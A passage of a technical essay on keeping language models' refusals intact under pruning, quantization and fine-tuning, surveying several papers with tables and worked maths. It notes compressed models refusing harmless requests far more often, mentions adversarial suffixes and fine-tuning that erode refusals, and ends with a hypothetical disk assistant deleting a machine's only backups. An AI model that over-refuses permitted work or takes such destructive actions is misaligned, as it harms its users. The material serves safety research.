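As its name suggests, the statement deals mainly with losses. Wang includes some unwanted inheritance, such as private data that the teacher memorized, but subliminal learning calls for a broader check. A report could also cover whether teacher and student share a starting model, how the teacher was trained, and how both score on tests unrelated to the transfer data. The student needs testing too, because equally biased teachers can pass on different amounts of their bias. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated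 a preference either at the beginning or at the end. The two kinds of teacher were about equally biased, but those trained on documents with the preference at the beginning passed on much less of it.

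## Can the directions that matter be protected?

The directions that matter can be partly protected. In recent experiments, compressed models kept more of their refusals when the compression method took safety into account. But some of these methods made the models more cautious than the originals, so they didn't preserve the original behavior. A list of important directions can also go out of date as the weights change, and it covers only the situations that someone thought to include.

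### Adding safety examples to the calibration data

Wanda, a popular pruning method, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the activation that passes through it, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. Weights that matter only for harmful requests therefore score near zero if the calibration data contain no such requests.

A single calibration text can change which direction the method keeps. In the earlier example, one direction had an eigenvalue of 50 on a rare kind of harmful request and 0.001 on everything else. If one of 128 calibration texts is such a request, the direction's average eigenvalue rises to about 0.39. The method will then keep it and discard the competing direction, whose eigenvalue is 0.01.

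Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of two Llama chat models. They calibrated Wanda once on ordinary instructions and once on harmful requests paired with refusals. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests that ended in an adversarial suffix, a string of text designed to defeat refusal.

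| Model | Original | Pruned, ordinary calibration | Pruned, refusal calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% | 24% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 13% | 4% |

The calibration and test requests came from the same collection, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of harm. Calibrating only on refusals is likely to hurt performance on ordinary tasks, because a weight that matters only for arithmetic gets a low score. Mixing in ordinary text should reduce this problem.

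### Adding a safety term to the quantization objective

Some quantization methods transform the weights before rounding them. The transformation leaves the full-precision model's outputs unchanged but reduces the rounding errors. These methods usually look for the transformation that keeps the rounded model's outputs closest to the original's.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, also push the rounded model away from the base model, the version that existed before alignment training. Their loss is

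KL(aligned ‖ quantized) − α × KL(base ‖ quantized).

The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the aligned model assigns the highest probability, and the second covers the 500 on which the aligned and base models differ most. Without this second restriction, perplexity rose to 69,031 at α = 1.

They stored both the weights and the activations of Llama 3.1 8B in 4 bits. On a multiple-choice test about safety, the original model scored 62.6%. It scored 57.5% when compressed with the best existing method and 60.1% with the new one, which recovered about half of the loss. Perplexity rose from 8.29 to 8.41, and average accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed. The safety gains were smaller for Llama 2 7B (0.8 points) and Qwen2 7B (0.3 points), and Llama 2 lost 1.1 points on ordinary tasks.

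Part of the gain may be luck, because Wee and colleagues compared settings of α on the same safety test they used to measure the gain. The score was 58.1% at α = 0.5, 60.1% at 0.75 and 59.0% at 1. The second term may also not be specific to safety. The calibration data were 128 passages from Wikipedia, and on such text an aligned model probably differs from its base model more in style than in how it handles harmful content.

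The loss can also favor a quantized model that overshoots the aligned one. Suppose the aligned model refuses a request 90% of the time and the base model refuses it 20% of the time. With α = 0.75, the loss is −1.02 for a quantized model that also refuses 90% of the time, but falls to −1.41 for one that refuses 95% of the time. Wee and colleagues argue that a simpler version of the loss is lowest when the quantized model matches the aligned one, but this example contradicts that claim as well.

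*Q-realign* (2026) treats the two aims as "inherently in conflict". It keeps the activations for harmless inputs close to their original values and moves those for harmful inputs further from the harmless ones.

### Keeping chosen components

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* protects parts of a network during dynamic pruning, which selects the channels (columns of a weight matrix) to use for each batch of requests. The protected version first runs a few tokens through several layers and compares the activations with stored averages for harmful and safe prompts. If the activations are closer to the harmful averages, it keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of the total, and fills the remaining places with the channels that score highest on the usual measure.

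With 30% of the channels pruned, Llama 2 7B Chat refused 57% of the test prompts, compared with 38% under ordinary dynamic pruning, a 50% increase for the same amount of computation. For Gemma 3 12B, the increase was 13%. Llama's refusal decisions also became more accurate, as described earlier, although the paper's text and table give different figures for the size of the improvement. The experiment didn't test general abilities, so any loss of usefulness is unknown. The method gives no protection when a harmful prompt doesn't resemble the stored ones.

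The equivalent in quantization is to leave important weights at full precision. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* scores each weight by its average squared gradient on safety and fairness examples, minus its average on ordinary text. The squared gradient approximates the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix, so the score doesn't account for combinations of weights. The method keeps the top 60% of weights in 16 bits and stores the rest in 4.

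The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B responded safely to harmful requests in three languages.

| Language | Original | Ordinary 4-bit | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |

The protected model followed ordinary instructions about as well as before, but it averages 11.2 bits per weight and so loses 60% of the memory saving. Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits. That version scored 73.8% on a multiple-choice safety test, compared with 75.9% for ordinary 4-bit quantization.

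The protected model is safer than the original, which is welcome but hard to explain, because a model that keeps 60% of its weights unchanged should behave more like the original than a fully quantized one does. In Korean, ordinary quantization changed the rate of safe responses by 6 points, while the protected version changed it by 51, so the method did not simply preserve the model's behaviour.

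### Repairing the model afterwards

Developers can also compress first and repair the damage later. In models that process images and text, *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) restores the pruned neurons that matter for safety and are also useful enough for ordinary tasks. *Q-resafe* (2025) trains a quantized model to prefer safe answers, changing only the weights that matter most for safety and periodically recalculating which weights those are.

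*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* removes further weights that contribute much more to unsafe answers than to safe ones. In an 8-bit version of Mistral 7B, this cut unsafe answers from 20.7% to 3.8%. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 21% to 41%, and a score for general usefulness fell from 8.13 to 7.13. The full-precision model had given unsafe answers 22.8% of the time, so quantization had not caused the original problem, and the method made the model more cautious than it had been before quantization.

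Retraining on safety examples can restore the original behaviour more faithfully. When Dhoka and colleagues included such examples in retraining their pruned Qwen model, it went back to refusing about as often as the original, even with only a million tokens of training. It also regained one of the original's faults, refusing half of all harmless requests.

### Training safety into flatter regions

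If the loss on safety examples rises only gently around the trained weights, rounding should do less harm. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, use a method called zeroth-order optimization to find such regions. At each step, the program draws a random direction v and computes the loss a short distance β on either side of the current weights θ. It then moves the weights against this estimate of the gradient:

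(f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)) / (2β) × v.

On average, this lowers the mean loss over a neighbourhood of θ, which is approximately the loss at θ plus ½β² times the sum of the curvatures. Suppose one setting of the weights has a loss of 0.10 and curvatures that sum to 1,000, while another has a loss of 0.12 and curvatures that sum to 100. With β = 0.01, the neighbourhood averages are 0.15 and 0.125, so the method favours the second, flatter setting.

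Llama 3 8B received 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then a short flattening stage on the layers most sensitive to disturbance. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests and how accurate it was on ordinary tasks.

| Version | Full precision | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations | Ordinary tasks, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% | 65.3% |
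| After safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% | 62.7% |
| After flattening | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% | 62.2% |

The extra safety training caused most of the improvement and most of the lost accuracy. Flattening made no difference on this test when only the weights were in 4 bits. A variant that flattened all the layers lowered that figure to 6.7%, which casts some doubt on the method used to select layers. Flattening helped more consistently when the activations were also in 4 bits.

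### Why a fixed list may fail

Many of these methods identify important weights or directions once and don't revise the list. Springer and colleagues argue that this is unsafe during fine-tuning, because training can start in a harmless direction and then curve into one that matters.

Their argument starts from the separate Fisher matrix for each skill, such as refusing. The directions with its largest eigenvalues form the sensitive subspace.

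A random change would almost miss this subspace. In a model with 3 billion weights, a random step has on average only about one thirty-millionth of its squared length in any given 100 directions. Yet fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusal. Springer and colleagues' explanation requires three conditions:

1. The skill's curvature is concentrated in a few directions.
2. At the start, the fine-tuning gradient g has almost no component in those directions.
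3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them. If H is the Hessian of that loss, the vector Hg must have a component of at least γ in the sensitive directions, weighted by how sensitive they are.

After a training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−tg + ½t²Hg.

By the second condition, the first term has almost no effect on the skill. By the drift theorem, the second term moves the weights into the sensitive directions by at least about ½γt². The loss of skill is half the square of this weighted distance, or γ²t⁴/8. Because the early loss grows as t⁴, doubling the training time makes it 16 times as large.

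Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, which start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.1xy, and the refusal loss depends only on y, with an eigenvalue of 8. At the start, changing y has no effect on the fine-tuning loss, so training moves only x. As x grows, raising y starts to lower the fine-tuning loss, so training raises y too. By time 1, x is about 1, y is about 0.05, and the refusal loss is about 0.01 nats. By time 2, y is about 0.2 and the refusal loss is about 0.16 nats.

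A developer who checked only the first gradient would have judged this training safe. But freezing y throughout would have prevented the damage, so the drift theorem alone doesn't rule out a fixed list of directions that the developer enforces at every step.

Such a list fails when the sensitive direction turns during training. If refusal depends on y + 0.05x², then at the start, where x = 0, only y matters, and a developer might freeze y. When training moves x to 2, y + 0.05x² still rises by 0.2, and the model loses the same 0.16 nats. The sensitive subspace can turn faster when there is only a small gap between the smallest eigenvalue on the list and the largest one left off it, and Ji and colleagues found no clear gap in the spectra they measured.

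A fixed reference can still be useful. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) subtracted a base model's weights from an aligned model's to get a fixed set of directions for each layer. After low-rank fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, it deleted the changes to the layers where those changes fitted the directions worst. In Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning had raised compliance with harmful requests from 5.2% to 25.3%, and the deletion reduced it to 6.9%. In Gemma 7B, fine-tuning had raised it from 9.3% to 70.5%, and the deletion reduced it only to 25.6%. Neither model became noticeably worse at summarizing dialogues, the task it had been trained for.

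### Testing the theory

Springer and colleagues scored harmfulness only before and after fine-tuning, so they did not measure how refusal loss grows with training time, which the fourth-power law predicts. A direct test would measure the KL divergence on refusals after, say, 10, 20 and 40 steps and check whether it grows about 16-fold each time the number of steps doubles.

The proof also has a gap. It shows that the loss is at least a term in t⁴ minus a remainder that may grow as t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴ (ten times as large at t = 0.1), so the result doesn't guarantee any early loss. In the two-weight example, suppose that refusal depends on y − 0.05x² instead. All three conditions still hold, but the drift in y and the turning of the sensitive direction nearly cancel, and refusal hardly changes. A fuller version of the theorem covers turning but requires the drift to outweigh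 it. The theory therefore describes how harmless training can weaken refusal, but doesn't prove that it must.

They did test the first condition, by computing Fisher matrices for models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. The eigenvalues fell steeply, as the theory requires. But they estimated each matrix from only 100 safe completions, after compressing the gradients to 4,096 dimensions. If each completion contributes one gradient, at most 100 eigenvalues can be non-zero, however many directions the skill uses. Their mathematical argument for a low rank would allow tens of thousands of directions in a single large weight matrix. Repeating the calculation with 1,000 and 10,000 completions would show whether the small sample caused the steep fall.

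They also proposed an overlap score, which multiplies the change in the weights by the Fisher matrix to predict how much harm fine-tuning has done. They fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and had another language model rate how harmful the models' answers were, from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the ratings.

| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, low-rank | Llama, all weights | Llama, low-rank |
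|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| School maths | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When training changed all the weights, most of the harmful datasets had higher overlap scores than the harmless ones. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected because they weaken refusal. The score identified harmful datasets better than it predicted damage, since school maths counted as harmless and had a low score, but training on it made Qwen almost as harmful as training on bad medical advice did.

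The score did not clearly track harmfulness with low-rank fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues suggest that low-rank updates introduce new dominant directions, which a Fisher matrix computed before training doesn't contain. If so, listing the directions to protect before training is least reliable for low-rank fine-tuning, one of the most popular ways of adapting a model. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's harmfulness rating was no worse after low-rank training on maths.

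### How compression differs from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning follows a path that a loss determines, while the errors from simple rounding are close to random. Springer and colleagues have a theorem for random changes. If a model has n weights and moves a short distance d in a random direction, the expected loss of skill is

d² × (sum of the skill's Fisher eigenvalues) / (2n).

Rounding moves every weight, so the total distance grows with the size of the model and offsets the apparent safety that large models get from the division by n. If each weight moves by about s, then d² is ns², the n cancels, and the expected loss is ½s² times the sum of the eigenvalues.

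On an evenly spaced grid, removing one bit doubles the spacing, which quadruples the expected loss. Going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies it by 256, and going from 4 to 2 multiplies it by another 16. If a model lost 0.0002 nats at 8 bits, it would lose about 0.05 at 4 bits and 0.8 at 2. This fits the general pattern that 8-bit models barely change and 2-bit models often fail.

Rounding can weaken refusal more than random errors would. Liu and colleagues, who developed the flattening method, also compared 4-bit rounding of the original Llama 3 8B with adding random noise to its weights. The last three columns give the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests, each measured by a different detector.

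| Change | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard | Missing refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Random noise | 13.9 | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |

The noise damaged the model's general predictions far more than rounding did, but damaged its refusals less. One possible reason is that calibrated rounding can push its errors into directions that matter only for refusing. Kadadekar found that neurons associated with safety absorbed more of the rounding error than other neurons, but did not show that this caused the lost refusals. The noise also affected every parameter, including any that rounding left alone, and this may have raised perplexity in particular.

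The theorem also assumes that changes are small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold. That approximation can greatly underestimate the effect of a larger change, as the earlier example of a firm refusal showed.

Pruning errors are less random still, because pruning selects weights by a rule. The pruning method that moves the weights the least is not always the safest. When Chhabra and Khalili removed the smallest half of Llama 2's weights, which is the shortest distance that pruning half of them can move the model, compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 16% to 60%. When they removed half the weights with Wanda, which also takes activations into account, compliance was only 17%. Some of the difference may be general damage, since their keyword search would count nonsense as compliance. Li and colleagues report that quantization errors usually build up smoothly, while pruning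 can cause sudden changes.

Pruning can also move the signals that a protective method relies on. Chhabra and Khalili looked for the layer and token position where a single direction best controlled refusal. This location changed in four of their five pruned models and in none of their four quantized models. But a change of location doesn't reliably indicate lost safety. In Llama 3, the location stayed the same after pruning with ordinary calibration data and moved after pruning with calibration data containing refusals, but the second model was safer.

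Developers often fine-tune a compressed model again, either to repair it or to adapt it to a new task. Springer and colleagues' argument applies directly here. A list of directions computed on the original model may already be inaccurate after compression, and further training can make it less accurate. *Q-resafe* recalculates the list during training, which handles this better than keeping a fixed list.

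### Protection needs examples

Using more bits per weight reduces the errors without requiring a list of what matters, but it takes more memory. By the random-direction formula, one extra bit per weight removes three quarters of the expected loss for every skill, including those nobody has tested. Methods that save memory by protecting some weights more than others use examples to choose which weights to protect.

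A developer could recompute the Fisher matrix for refusals after every training step to track the sensitive directions as they change, but the matrix would still describe only the requests in the dataset. Flattening the loss has the same limit, because it applies only to the safety examples supplied.

Protection may extend beyond the examples if several behaviours share a mechanism. The critical-weight method calculated its safety scores from English requests, yet the largest changes were in Korean and Arabic. But a shared mechanism is more plausible for one request in three languages than for values that arise in quite different situations.

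The assistant that manages a company's disks might have been calibrated on thousands of refused requests about weapons and fraud. None of them involves a harmless instruction to free some space on a machine where the only backups are in a folder named "old stuff". If protecting those backups depends on weights that the refusals also use, calibration will preserve that behavior. Otherwise, the method may remove the weights it depends on. Adding an example of such a machine to the calibration data might be enough, but a developer would first have to think of the case, and could then also test for it. The most dangerous gaps are therefore the situations nobody thought of, because they are missing from both the calibration data and the tests.
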